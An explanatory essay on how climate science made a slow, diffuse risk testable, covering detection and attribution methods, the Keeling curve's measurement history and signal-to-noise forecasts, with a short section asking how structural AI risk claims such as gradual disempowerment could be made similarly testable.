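# How climate science made a diffuse risk testable, and what AI risk research could learn from it

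## What detection and attribution mean, and why slow, diffuse risks are hard to test

Detection and attribution is the branch of climate science that studies whether an observed change is larger than natural variation would plausibly produce and, if so, what caused it. It provides the main evidence for the best-known findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In *Detection and Attribution of Climate Change*, a chapter of the IPCC's fifth assessment, Bindoff, Stott and colleagues (2013) judged it at least 95% likely that human activities caused more than half of the rise in global surface temperature between 1951 and 2010.

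A statement like that is hard to justify because warming is slow, has many causes acting at once, and never happens as a single event that investigators could examine afterwards, as they would a plane crash. There is also no second Earth without factories to serve as a control. Shepherd (2021) points out in *Bringing physical reasoning into statistical practice in climate-change science* that there is only one planet, so climate scientists cannot repeat the experiment to check a doubtful result, as other scientists do.

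Under these conditions, almost any explanation will fit the data. RealClimate (2010), a blog written by climate scientists, warned against fitting a straight line or smooth curve to the temperature record, attributing it to outside influences, and attributing whatever is left to natural variability. Because the analyst chose the curve to fit the record, it would fit just as well if the sun had caused the warming. Bindoff and colleagues discuss studies that assumed a straight-line human trend and explained much of the rest with a natural swing of about 70 years in the Atlantic. If human warming sped up over the century, a straight line misses part of it, and this method would wrongly attribute that part to the Atlantic. A study that derived the human trend from physics found a smaller role for the Atlantic.

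### The basic terms

The terms are easier to learn from a small example. In this invented case, a nurse drives the same road to the hospital for early, late and weekend shifts and logs every trip. For six years, the drive to her early shift averages 30 minutes. Then families move into a new housing estate beside the road, and the drive seems to be getting longer. She blames the estate, but her husband blames the new traffic lights at the bridge.

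Rain, school holidays and breakdowns make some trips longer than others. This is *noise*, the variation that would occur without the suspected cause. In the climate, most noise comes from fluctuations within the system itself, such as El Niño, which climate scientists call internal variability. The six years of log before the estate opened are her *baseline*, which gives the level, trend and variation against which she judges what came later. A baseline is usually a compromise. The IPCC measures warming against the years 1850 to 1900 because instruments began to cover most of the globe then, although people had already been adding carbon dioxide to the air. *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC's 2021 report, puts the temperature change between about 1750 and that period at roughly 0.1 °C, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

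The families moving in are the *forcing*, an influence from outside the system that pushes it to change. Greenhouse gases, volcanic dust and changes in sunlight are forcings on the climate. The nurse can measure the forcing in her case by counting occupied houses, without looking at the log. The *signal* is the change that a given cause should produce in the data, which for her is a certain number of extra minutes for every hundred families.

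A signal of "longer trips" alone would not settle the quarrel with her husband, since the traffic lights also make trips longer. But the estate should slow her early weekday trips and barely affect her weekend ones, while the lights should delay her on every shift. A pattern like this, which lets us recognise a cause, is that cause's *fingerprint*. Santer (2024) makes a similar point about the climate in *A Brief History of Climate Fingerprinting*: the characteristic marks of different causes are clearer in detailed patterns than in a single global average. The last term is the *counterfactual*, an estimate of how long the same trips, in the same months and the same rain, would have taken if nobody had built the estate.

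*Good Practice Guidance Paper on Detection and Attribution* (Hegerl, Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues, 2010) formally defines the two main terms. The paper came out of an expert meeting in Geneva and never went through the IPCC's formal review. *Detection* means showing that the climate has changed in some defined statistical sense, without explaining why. A change is detected if internal variability alone would have had only a small chance of producing it, for example less than 10%. *Attribution* means evaluating how much each of several causes contributed to the change, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

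If the nurse's early trips now average 35 minutes, and hardly any month in the baseline passed 33, she has detected a change, but she has not yet shown what caused it. Proving that the estate is full would not establish the cause either. In their lecture slides *Detection and attribution*, Zwiers and Wen similarly warn that knowing the total forcing pushes temperatures upward is not the same as having found the cause of the observed warming.

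Closing that gap beyond doubt would require controlled experiments on the climate system, which scientists cannot do. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) therefore uses a weaker standard with two conditions. The observed change must agree with the response that scientists expect from the proposed combination of causes, and it must disagree with physically plausible explanations that leave out important parts of that combination. Agreement alone is easy to achieve, so the second condition is needed to rule out explanations like the husband's traffic lights.

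### The four elements of a study

Using the definitions from the guidance paper, Bindoff and colleagues list four things that any detection and attribution study needs:

1. Observations of one or more variables that physical reasoning connects with the process in question. For the climate this might be surface temperature; for the nurse it is the log.
2. An estimate of how the outside influences developed before and during the period, including possible rivals. A study of greenhouse gases also needs a history of the sun, and the nurse needs the date on which the lights went in.
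3. A quantitative, physically based account of how these influences affect the observed variables, usually in the form of a model. The nurse would have to know how many cars a hundred families put on the road at half past six, and what that many cars do to the queue.
4. An estimate of the variation that the system generates without any outside push, such as the spread of the log in the six quiet years.

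The second element is strongest for carbon dioxide, thanks to the long record known as the Keeling curve. The third attracts the most suspicion because it involves models. But Bindoff and colleagues say plainly that attribution is impossible without some kind of model, since nobody can observe a world from which one forcing is missing. The model can be as simple as a set of statistical assumptions, and it need not be right in every respect. If temperatures fall after a large eruption in the way a model predicts, but by more, scientists can still attribute the cooling to the volcano, though they should trust the model's details less.

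Researchers can build the missing comparison by running full climate models with only the sun and volcanoes changing. The IPCC calls this the equivalent of a "control Earth" without human influence. The average of these runs across many models did not reproduce the warming after 1970. Runs that included human influences reproduced the century's temperature trend on average, though some individual runs did not.

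Bindoff and colleagues also work through a simple example of how the four elements fit together. The observations are yearly global temperatures from 1861 to 2012. Climate models produce one curve for the response to human influences and another for the response to the sun and volcanoes. The analyst multiplies each curve by a number, called a *scaling factor*, chosen so that the sum of the scaled curves best fits the observations. The scaling factor is 0.9 for the human curve and 0.7 for the natural one.

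To check whether chance could have produced those scaling factors, the analyst applies the same fit to *control runs*, long simulations in which no outside influence changes. The factors from these runs scatter around zero, and the width of the scatter shows how large they can get from internal variability alone. The pair from the real observations lies clearly outside that scatter, so the analyst has detected both responses. After scaling, human influences account for 0.6 to 0.9 °C of warming between 1951 and 2010.

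That estimate depends on the shape of the human curve over time and hardly at all on its height, because the fit corrects the height. A model that warms too strongly therefore gives about the same answer as one that warms too weakly. A wrong shape or an omitted cause would distort the result. A single global series gives little protection against either error, which is one reason full-scale studies, especially those that use Klaus Hasselmann's optimal fingerprinting, work with whole patterns.

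### What makes a claim testable

To test a claim, researchers need a quantity that is measured the same way over time. They need to state how they expect it to change and how it would behave without the suspected cause. They also need to decide in advance what threshold separates success from failure.

The nurse could make "The estate has ruined my drive" testable by writing down in August that her early trips in October will average more than 33 minutes, that without the estate they would average about 30, and that her weekend trips will take as long as before. The early trips averaged more than 33 minutes in five of the 72 months in her baseline, so noise alone would push the average past 33 minutes about 7% of the time.

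The date on the note matters. Suppose she writes nothing down, waits, and announces success in the first month that passes 33 minutes. If the months vary independently, the probability that noise alone produces at least one such month within a year is 1 − (67/72)¹², or 58%, compared with 5/72, or about 7%, for any single month.

The IPCC met this problem in questions that governments ask, such as whether human activity caused the long drought in the Sahel. People ask about the Sahel because the drought was extreme, so that drought is not a fair sample for testing the answer. Hegerl and colleagues therefore tell researchers to state their selection criteria and to choose data from places and periods where they expect a response from their understanding of the process, never because a response has already appeared there. The impacts volume of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) likewise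 refers to a margin of error specified in advance.

Climate scientists do not fully meet this standard. They mostly test their ideas on a temperature record they have already seen, and Shepherd objects that the classical significance test was meant for researchers who have not yet looked at the data and have no prior knowledge. The objection is fair, but it is weaker because the expected pattern comes from physics rather than from the record, which leaves analysts less freedom to choose a pattern after seeing what fits.

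A claim can also be precise and still not worth testing. RealClimate (2008) gives the example of comparing a climate model's weather on a particular day with the real weather. Weather is chaotic, so everyone expects the two to disagree, and nobody learns anything when they do. A test is informative when the theory gives good reason to expect a match.

### A matter of degree

One cold winter could not refute the theory of human-caused warming, because the climate's internal fluctuations can temporarily outweigh the long-term trend. The IPCC illustrates this with a large ensemble, a set of simulations that use the same model and forcings and differ only in their internal fluctuations. Over a single 11-year period, some of the simulations show surface warming and others show cooling, although all of them warm in the long run.

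A failed detection is ambiguous too. The signal may be weak compared with the noise, or the analyst may be looking at the wrong quantity. The IPCC gives the example of annual rainfall averaged over the globe, which hides the effect of greenhouse gases because they should make some latitudes wetter and others drier. In 1990 the IPCC's first assessment reported that theory and models pointed to warming already under way, but that nobody could yet separate its signal from natural variability. That finding reflected the data available at the time and did not refute the theory.

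This could easily become an excuse for never giving up a theory, but researchers can calculate how large an error each excuse requires and check it against observations. Bindoff and colleagues calculate that the warming since 1951 could be explained without human influence only if climate models understated the standard deviation of internal variability by a factor of at least three, and comparisons with observations give no sign of so large an error. The theory that humans caused the warming could also fail. If the modelled response had to be multiplied by 10 to match observations (a scaling factor of 10), they write, some other cause might be at work, and any claim of attribution would be in doubt.

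Attribution findings also come with different levels of confidence. When IPCC authors call it "very likely" that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming, they mean that they can reject the hypothesis that the gases caused half or less at the 10% significance level. They then use expert judgement to lower the stated confidence where they suspect errors that the statistics miss.

Shepherd adds a warning about what such percentages mean. The nurse's 7% is the probability of a slow October if only noise is at work. It is *not* the probability that only noise is at work, given that October was slow. To get from one to the other she needs Bayes' theorem, which for two competing explanations reads:

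odds of noise after the data = odds of noise before × P(data if noise) / P(data if estate)

If a real effect from the estate would push October past the threshold half the time, the ratio is 0.07/0.5, or 0.14. If she thought the two explanations equally likely in August, the probability that October was noise falls to 12%. If she had no reason to suspect the estate and put the odds at nine to one for noise, the same October result still leaves that probability at 56%. The physical reasons to suspect a cause therefore matter a great deal, and a significance test cannot replace them.

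### The same difficulty with AI

*Structural AI risk* is harm that arises from how artificial intelligence changes incentives, institutions and power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. One version is *gradual disempowerment*, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a chain of steps. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and spend, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. As AI takes over that work, both reasons weaken, a loss of influence in one system speeds up losses in the others, and people may end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes. Critics dispute the steps, but a more basic complaint, which has some force, is that such claims are too vague to be proved wrong. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay wealthy and the economy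 booms while they lose influence over it; in the harsher one, they struggle to afford necessities. Both rising and falling living standards would therefore fit the hypothesis. The paper does name something measurable, the share of US economic output that pays for labour, which has stayed near 60% for over a century and which Kulveit and colleagues expect to drift towards zero in such a transition. But they don't say how fast it would fall, so a share of 60% in any given year would not count against them. Climate scientists in 1990 had no detectable signal either, but they had good measurements of carbon dioxide emissions and models from which to calculate how large the signal should be.

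## How the Keeling curve made a global change measurable

In the mid-1950s nobody could tell from measurements whether carbon dioxide was building up in the air. Scientists had suggested since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide from burning coal might accumulate and warm the planet, but the measurements disagreed too much to show a trend. Keeling reports in *The Influence of Mauna Loa Observatory on the Development of Atmospheric CO2* that published values ranged from under 200 parts per million (ppm) near the North Pole to over 350 ppm near the equator. One part per million means one molecule of carbon dioxide in every million molecules of air.

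Measurements by the American chemist Charles David Keeling ended this confusion. Most researchers at the time thought the scatter reflected real variation in carbon dioxide. Chemists at a new network of stations in Scandinavia, who captured the gas in a solution of barium hydroxide, also found large differences from place to place. If carbon dioxide varied that much, researchers would need a large network to detect a global trend, and traditional chemical methods would be accurate enough. This reasoning was circular, because those methods were producing much of the scatter.

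Keeling began to suspect this in 1955, as a young researcher at the California Institute of Technology. Around midday he measured nearly the same carbon dioxide concentration, about 315 ppm, in forests, on beaches and over the open ocean. At 3,500 metres in California's White Mountains, the concentration hardly changed over five days. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009), whose second author is Keeling's son Ralph, reports that the elder Keeling learned from this that the Earth might behave with surprising regularity, and that only very accurate measurements would reveal it.

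### How Keeling removed the noise

Keeling's chance came with the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research campaign that began in 1957. Harry Wexler, director of research at the US Weather Bureau, interviewed him for fifteen minutes and decided to back continuous measurements on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. Other planners thought the equipment was needlessly expensive.

Keeling measured the concentration of carbon dioxide in dry air. Water vapour dilutes the other gases in a sample, so humid air holds fewer carbon dioxide molecules per million even if nothing has added or removed any. Reporting the concentration for dry air removes that variation. Concentration is also convenient because winds mix the gas around the globe, and the yearly average at one good site turned out to be close to the global average.

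A site for measuring global carbon dioxide should be far from cities and vegetation, which avoids most of the noise from nearby chimneys, soils and leaves. The Mauna Loa station stands about 3,400 metres up, surrounded by bare lava and thousands of kilometres of ocean, and the South Pole has no plants or traffic. Measuring at both sites also guards against mistaking a local change for a global one, since a leaking volcanic vent in Hawaii would not affect samples from Antarctica.

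Even at a remote site, weather sometimes brings in unrepresentative air, and an occasional sample cannot show whether it was taken at such a moment. Keeling's own laboratory method was very accurate but took over an hour per sample, so he chose an infrared gas analyser, which measures how much infrared light the carbon dioxide in the air absorbs. It could run all day while a pen drew the result on a paper chart, where a passing disturbance appeared as a wobble in the line. The choice was risky because the manufacturer had designed the device for industry, did not claim that it was accurate enough, and could not lend him one to test.

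Instruments also drift, which is a serious problem when looking for a slow trend. An analyser that reads slightly higher each month will produce a rising curve even if the air never changes. Keeling dealt with this by regularly feeding the analyser bottled reference gases whose carbon dioxide content he had determined in the laboratory. The bottled gases can drift too, so he built a chain of comparisons. According to Sundquist and Keeling, his team compared each working bottle 20 to 30 times in the field with a longer-lasting one, compared that one at least 50 times before and after use with others kept in California, and checked some of those at least 150 times against gases measured directly with a mercury manometer. Over 15 years they found a drift of 0.06 ppm.

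The calibration chain missed an error. Keeling had mixed his reference gases with pure nitrogen, because oxygen might spoil them in storage. In the early 1970s his team discovered that the oxygen in real air changed the analyser's response, and that every value in the record was between 2.5 and 4 ppm too low, a gap equal to several years of rise. Because the error had been there from the beginning, it lowered the whole curve but hardly changed its slope, so conclusions based on differences between years still held.

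Even on Mauna Loa, about half the charts showed some disturbance from volcanic vents, human activity on the island, or air that had risen past vegetation on the slopes. *The Concentration and Isotopic Abundances of Carbon Dioxide in the Atmosphere* (Keeling, 1960) reported averages only for periods when the wind blew downslope or strongly from the side and the concentration stayed nearly constant for several hours.

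An analyst who discards whatever looks wrong can produce almost any trend. Keeling's rule mostly avoids this because it selects data by the wind and the steadiness of the line, and neither depends on whether this year's value is higher than last year's. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that now runs the observatory, uses similar rules today. According to its *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*, the data must vary little within each hour and from one hour to the next, and must show some persistence from day to day. After this filtering, daily values typically differ from their weekly average by only 0.38 ppm. Flask samples provide a further check, and Keeling was just as strict about those. At the South Pole, the person filling a flask waited for a wind of at least 5 knots, breathed out, breathed in slightly, and walked ten steps into the wind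 without exhaling.

Keeling's final choice was to measure continuously. Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, where Keeling worked from 1956, had expected the campaign to provide a reliable baseline that somebody could check again in 10 or 20 years. Infrequent checks are cheaper, but they don't show what happened in between. The largest remaining variation at Mauna Loa was seasonal. Nobody had properly measured it before, and identifying and removing it required an unbroken series.

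### What the first years showed

The Mauna Loa analyser began measuring CO2 in March 1958, and its first-day reading was within 1 ppm of the value Keeling had predicted. He later called the match an accident. The concentration rose in April and again in May. Then power failures stopped the equipment for weeks, and when measurements resumed in July, the concentration had dropped below the March value. Keeling worried that the data would be hopelessly erratic.

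Over the following months, the measurements revealed a seasonal cycle. Carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa peaks around May, just before plants in the northern temperate zone put out new leaves, then falls by roughly 5 ppm until autumn as they absorb the gas. It rises again as plant matter decays. In 1959 the cycle repeated almost exactly.

Keeling's 1960 paper gave two pieces of evidence that land plants caused the seasonal swing in carbon dioxide. First, the swing grew larger towards the north, where more land plants grow with the seasons, and samples from the southern hemisphere showed no such cycle. Second, the carbon that entered and left the air over the year had the same low share of the heavier isotope, carbon-13, as plant material, because plants take up the lighter carbon-12 more readily. Keeling called the conclusion tentative because he had few isotope measurements.

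Keeling could detect the rise so soon because the seasonal cycle was regular. A reading in May of one year and another in October of the next would have shown a fall, because the seasonal swing was several times larger than a year's increase. Keeling compared the same months in different years and found that wherever he had more than a year of data, the second year averaged higher than the first. The South Pole, with the longest record, showed a rise of about 1.3 ppm a year. Mongabay's *Scientists mark 50th Anniversary of the Keeling Curve* (2008) includes Ralph Keeling's observation that convincing evidence would have taken decades if readings had been as rare as those oceanographers take of the North Atlantic's overturning circulation.

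Two years of measurements were enough to detect a rise in carbon dioxide, but establishing its rate took longer. Keeling noted in 1960 that fossil fuel would add about 1.4 ppm a year if all the gas stayed in the air, nearly the same as the rise measured at the South Pole. He warned against concluding from this that the oceans absorbed nothing, because a small change in the much larger seasonal exchange with plants could have offset what the oceans took up. After four years of measurements on Mauna Loa, it was clear that only about half of the fossil carbon was staying in the air.

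Later data confirmed that the change was global. Keeling and colleagues (1976) report that the yearly average CO2 concentration at Mauna Loa rose by 3.4% between 1959 and 1971. The rise slowed in the mid-1960s and then sped up, and the rise at the South Pole followed a similar pattern.

The monthly values for 1959 average about 313 ppm on Keeling's original scale, or about 316 ppm after the correction for oxygen. The preprint *Global Carbon Budget 2026* puts the global average for 2025 at 425.6 ppm, 35% above the corrected 1959 figure. The preindustrial level, around 1750, was about 278 ppm. At Mauna Loa itself, the average for June 2026 was 431.44 ppm, according to NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6*.

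### From a rise to its cause

The Keeling curve detected a rise in carbon dioxide, but the rise could not be attributed to people just because it happened in an industrial age. Volcanoes, dying forests or a warming ocean could in principle have released the extra gas. To rule them out, scientists compared the amount of carbon that people emit with the amount that appears in the air, and looked for chemical traces that the other sources would not leave.

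*Global Carbon Budget 2026* gives the current amounts. In 2025, people emitted 10.5 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels and cement and another 1.2 billion tonnes by clearing forests and otherwise changing land use, for a total of 11.7 billion. (These figures count only the carbon; the same emissions weigh 42.8 billion tonnes as carbon dioxide.)

To compare this with Keeling's curve, we need to convert tonnes to parts per million. The atmosphere contains about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of air. One millionth of that, at 12 grams of carbon per mole, comes to roughly 2.1 billion tonnes. The factor that carbon researchers use is 2.124 billion tonnes per ppm, so:

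emissions in 2025: 11.7 / 2.124 = 5.5 ppm

observed rise during 2025: 2.06 ppm

fraction that stayed in the air: 2.06 / 5.5 = 37%

The other 63% went into the ocean, plants and soils. Separate estimates put the ocean's share at 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon and the land's at 3.6 billion. Together with the 4.4 billion that stayed in the air, these leave 0.5 billion tonnes unaccounted for, which is well within the uncertainties.

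The 37% is lower than usual. The fraction averaged about half from 2015 to 2024, and was close to 70% in 2024. It varies mostly because tropical vegetation takes up less carbon in the hot, dry conditions of El Niño and more in the opposite phase, La Niña. The Met Office's *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, for example, lowers the expected rise for the year from 2.56 to 2.37 ppm because of La Niña.

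The definition of a year's rise also matters. dpa-AFX's *Record CO2 Levels To Impact World For Centuries* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's figure of a 2.8 ppm increase for 2025. That figure compares the 2025 average with the 2024 average, so it includes part of the 2024 El Niño surge, while the 2.06 ppm figure measures growth from the beginning to the end of 2025. Dividing 2.8 by 5.5 would give 51%, but it would mix two different periods.

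Attribution depends on the difference between the carbon people emitted and the carbon that stayed in the air. If nature had been a net source of carbon, the rise would have been larger than human emissions. It was smaller by 7.3 billion tonnes of carbon, about eight times the combined standard uncertainty of the two figures, so the ocean and land together removed carbon from the air. They have also done so on average over the whole period since 1959.

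The sum shows that nature as a whole absorbed carbon, but not that every part of it did. Measurements of the water show that the carbon stored in the ocean's interior is increasing, so it is very unlikely that the ocean is a net source of carbon while forests absorb even more.

Isotopes give independent evidence. Coal, oil and gas formed mostly from ancient plants, so they are poor in carbon-13, and burning them should lower its share in the air. Keeling and two colleagues compared air collected in 1955 and 1956 with air from 1977 and 1978 and found such a decline. Volcanic gas is not poor enough in carbon-13 to have caused it. Burning forests would lower the share as well, but living wood contains radioactive carbon-14, which has decayed completely in fossil fuels. The American chemist Hans Suess had found by 1955 that recent wood contained less carbon-14 than older wood, as it should if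 carbon from fossil fuels was diluting the air. (Nuclear weapons tests then added so much carbon-14 to the atmosphere that this test became much harder to use.)

Oxygen provides another test. If combustion is causing the rise in carbon dioxide, oxygen must fall, because burning uses it up. Carbon dioxide escaping from a volcano or from warm seawater would not lower oxygen. The expected change is tiny compared with the 21% of the air that is oxygen, and Ralph Keeling had to develop a new technique to measure it. Records since about 1990 show the decline. They also help researchers estimate how much of the carbon dioxide that leaves the air goes into plants and how much into the ocean, because growing plants give off oxygen when they take in carbon dioxide, while seawater that dissolves the gas does not.

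Each rival explanation fails at least one of these tests. Volcanoes fail the oxygen and carbon-13 tests, the ocean fails because it is gaining carbon, and shrinking forests fail because the land as a whole is taking carbon up. Fossil fuel passes every test, and its contribution can be calculated from energy statistics compiled for other purposes. The attribution is unusually secure, in large part because carbon atoms are conserved, so the totals have to balance.

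### What the curve left open

Keeling measured a cause of climate change, not the climate itself. In terms of the four elements of a study, his record supplies much of the history of one outside influence. It contains no temperatures, so a person could accept every point on it and still doubt that the planet was warming or that anyone would suffer. Keeling made this distinction himself after nearly 20 years of data. He called the rise in carbon dioxide "unquestionable", but wrote that many scientists "now claim" that higher temperatures would endanger people. Detecting the warming took decades longer than detecting the rise in carbon dioxide, because natural variation in temperature is much larger relative to the signal.

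The physicist Will Happer thinks that more carbon dioxide is a good thing, but Revkin, in *Even Without Trump, a Vital Challenge*, quotes him in favour of federal support for "honest, well calibrated measurements" of the atmosphere, the oceans and the sun. People who disagree about harm can still agree on an indicator, and this is a large part of the Keeling curve's value.

### Interruptions, and what a gap costs

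The record came close to ending several times. In 1964, budget cuts ordered by Congress briefly interrupted it, and Sundquist and Keeling think it would probably have stopped for good if Keeling had not fought for it. In the 1970s and 1980s, officials at two federal agencies tried to transfer the work to NOAA. Funders tended to regard it as routine monitoring, which a creative scientist should leave to others. One funder required two new discoveries a year. Keeling kept going largely on two- to three-year grants. In November 2022 the volcano erupted and cut off the observatory, so the scientists measured from neighbouring Maunakea until the following July.

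The record's funding is again under threat. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a fiscal 2026 budget that would have ended funding for the Mauna Loa observatory. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* that the administration's fiscal 2027 proposal would also cut the funding. Congress has softened the administration's science cuts so far, but the Keeling curve's budget has been shrinking, according to Revkin's *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World*, and Ralph Keeling has helped set up a foundation to seek other funding. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) warns that political and funding decisions also threaten the satellite and ocean measurements that show how fast the planet is gaining heat.

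Scripps and NOAA have measured carbon dioxide side by side on Mauna Loa since 1974, with separate instruments. If one programme ended, the series would continue but lose its best check. The stated uncertainty of each yearly average comes from the differences between the two programmes' results, as DataHub's *co2 ppm* explains, and could not be calculated that way with only one.

If both CO2 monitoring programmes at Mauna Loa stopped for a month, the damage would be small. NOAA fills in missing months by adding the usual seasonal value to the trend, which works because the seasons are so regular. However, these estimates cannot reveal an unexpected change. If both programmes had been shut throughout 2024, other stations would have detected that year's record rise, but an estimate from the trend at Mauna Loa would have missed it, and nobody could have sampled that year's air there later.

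Longer gaps also put the calibration at risk. If Keeling's programme had closed in 1970 and a new team had started in 1975 with reference gases mixed in air instead of nitrogen, their first readings would have been 2.5 to 4 ppm higher for the same air. That would have looked like three to five extra years of rise at the 1960s rate of about 0.8 ppm a year, and without measurements on both scales nobody could have said how much of the jump was real. The nurse would have the same problem if she took a year off and then began timing her trips from the garage instead of the front door. So does anyone tracking AI use with a survey that changes its question between rounds. Keeling avoided the problem by keeping his old nitrogen mixtures after he introduced the new ones, so he could compare the two directly.

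## Measuring natural variation and predicting when a signal should appear

Keeling needed only two years to show that carbon dioxide was rising, because most of the noise in his record was a seasonal cycle that he could remove by comparing the same month in different years. A warming trend is harder to detect. El Niño can warm a single year by a tenth of a degree or more, roughly what greenhouse gases now add in five years, and it returns at irregular intervals, so researchers can't remove it as cleanly. To predict when warming should become visible, they have to know how large the natural swings are and how long they last.

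### The signal-to-noise ratio of a trend

The *signal-to-noise ratio* of a trend is the trend divided by its standard error, the typical size of the trend that noise alone would produce over the same number of years. Researchers often state the ratio in sigmas, after the Greek letter for standard deviation, so a three-sigma trend is three times its standard error.

If the noise in each year is independent of the noise in every other year, the standard error of a straight-line trend through n yearly values is about

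standard error = s × √(12 / n³)

where s is the standard deviation of the yearly noise. Doubling the length of the record divides the standard error by 2.8. A longer record supplies more values to average, and it also gives the trend more time to pull away from noise that stays the same size.

Real years are not independent. If roadworks slow the nurse's trips in March, they may well slow them in April too, so two slow months in a row tell her less than they seem to. In the climate, the ocean has a similar effect because it stores heat, and a warm year leaves warm water behind for the next. Wigley and Barnett, in *Detection of the Greenhouse Effect in the Observations*, a chapter of the IPCC's first assessment (1990), note that most climate records show this persistence. It enlarges the slow swings, which are the easiest to confuse with a trend. If the correlation between one year and the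 next is r, and it fades steadily (r² after two years, r³ after three), the standard error grows to about

standard error = s × √(12 / n³) × √((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Suppose that temperature rises by 0.02 degrees a year, that the yearly noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and that r is 0.5. After 20 years, the standard error of the trend would be 0.1 × √(12/8000), or 0.0039 degrees a year, if the noise were uncorrelated. The correlation multiplies this by √3, which gives 0.0067 degrees a year, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.02/0.0067, or 3.0.

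| Length of record | Ratio if years were independent | Ratio with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 years | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| 30 years | 9.5 | 5.5 |

The formula is an approximation for long records and is somewhat pessimistic for short ones; an exact calculation gives 1.3 for the ten-year case. With this correlation, 30 yearly values determine the trend about as precisely as ten independent readings spread over the same 30 years. An analyst who ignored the correlation would raise too many false alarms, because noise alone would cross the supposed two-sigma threshold about 12% of the time instead of 2%.

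A more serious error is to assume that the noise fades within a few years when some of it lasts for decades. In the worked example, the standard error over 100 years would be only 0.06 °C per century. But Wigley and Barnett report that random weather, whose effects the ocean stores and releases, might produce natural trends of up to 0.3 °C per century. Under the formula, such a trend would be a five-sigma detection, even though noise alone caused it. The observed warming at the time was between 0.3 and 0.6 °C over about a century, so whether anyone had detected a human signal depended heavily on how much the climate varies naturally over many decades.

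### Three sources of noise estimates

The instrumental record is the most direct source for estimating natural variation. Hansen, Johnson and colleagues (1981), in *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, calculated the standard deviation of global temperature over the previous century and found that it grew from 0.1 °C for ten-year intervals to 0.2 °C for the full century. These figures include the effects of volcanic eruptions, measurement errors and any greenhouse warming that had already happened, so they probably overstate the internal variability in that period and set a cautious threshold for detecting a signal. However, the record is too short to show how much hundred-year trends vary, because a hundred years of thermometer readings contain only one such trend.

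Tree rings, ice cores, corals and boreholes record the climate from before people had any significant influence on it. Santer and Wigley (2007), in *Progress in Detection and Attribution Research*, list them as one of two substitutes for the parallel Earth without human influence that researchers lack. But the width of a tree ring depends on rain, soil and the tree's age as well as temperature, and a reconstruction from scattered sites can exaggerate or smooth out the variations researchers want to measure. Volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun also affected the past climate, so even a perfect reconstruction would show total natural variation, and researchers would still have to separate out the part generated within the climate system.

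Santer and Wigley's other substitute is the control run, which contains only internal variability and can be as long as computing power allows. In 1990, Wigley and Barnett had only a 100-year run from a full model of ocean and atmosphere, so they compared it with a 100,000-year run from a much simpler model. Most 100-year stretches of the simple run looked just like the full model's run, but a significant fraction contained large century-long trends. The full model's run might therefore have varied unusually little by chance. By 2019, researchers could combine 7,200 years of control runs from 36 models.

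Models can still get the variability wrong, and more years of simulation will not correct that. They can also drift, because a simulated ocean may take centuries to settle, and analysts have to remove the drift before measuring the noise. Santer and Wigley reject some critics' claim that fingerprint researchers simply trust the models here, since many studies compare simulated noise with observed noise. They add that this comparison is reliable for annual and decadal swings, because the observations cover a long enough period. It is much weaker for swings of 30 to 40 years, which could most easily be mistaken for greenhouse warming.

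### Forecasts of the date

With an estimate of natural variation and a predicted signal, researchers can calculate in advance when the signal should stand out. Earlier forecasts were less specific. *Climatic change* (1975), for example, argued that a natural cooling since 1940 had more than cancelled the effect of carbon dioxide and would give way to pronounced warming "within a decade or so". The forecast was right about the direction but did not state how much warming would count as more than chance.

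In *Detecting Climate Change due to Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, Madden and Ramanathan (1980) compared the warming that climate models predicted with the noise, which they measured as the year-to-year variation in temperature at 60° north. According to the models, the warming should already have been detectable, but it was not. They suggested that the ocean might be delaying it by more than a decade, or that something else was cooling the planet and hiding it. After allowing for the delay and for uncertainty in the models, they put the latest date for detection at about 2000.

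Hansen and colleagues, atmospheric physicists at NASA, made a more specific forecast. Using the century of observations described above, they predicted that warming from carbon dioxide would exceed one standard deviation of natural variation in the 1980s and two in the 1990s.

The forecast depended little on how far the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles, the most disputed number in the field. Hansen and colleagues tried values from 1.4 to 5.6 °C and got the same dates. The processes that make a climate sensitive, such as the increase in water vapour as air warms, act only after some warming has happened. A sensitive planet therefore takes longer to approach its final temperature, and its early warming looks much like that of a less sensitive one. Future emissions also made little difference, because the scenarios hardly diverged before 2000. A large volcanic eruption could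 delay the warming, but by no more than several years unless multiple eruptions coincided.

Hansen and colleagues also wrote that "nominal confidence" in the carbon dioxide theory would reach about 85% at one sigma and 98% at two. Those percentages are the probabilities that noise alone would stay below each level, and treating them as confidence in the theory is the confusion Shepherd warns about. They would equal the probability of the theory only under particular assumptions about how plausible it was beforehand.

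Both forecasts did fairly well. Madden and Ramanathan's first date had already failed when they published it, but their later limit held, and both of their explanations for the missing warming were partly right. The ocean was absorbing heat, and Santer and Wigley report that sulphate particles from human pollution were masking some of the greenhouse effect. Hansen and colleagues' dates agree well with later results. The IPCC first reported a discernible human influence in the mid-1990s, and the signal passed three sigma in two satellite datasets in 1998. The match is loose because those results rest on other data and on patterns rather than a single global average.

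### What a missing signal can show

Failing to find a signal before the date when it should appear is only weak evidence against the theory. In the worked example, with a two-sigma threshold, a real trend of 0.02 degrees a year would fail the test after ten years about 83% of the time, while data with no trend would fail it 98% of the time. Because failure is likely either way, by Bayes' theorem someone who thought the two cases equally likely should lower their probability of warming only from 50% to 46%.

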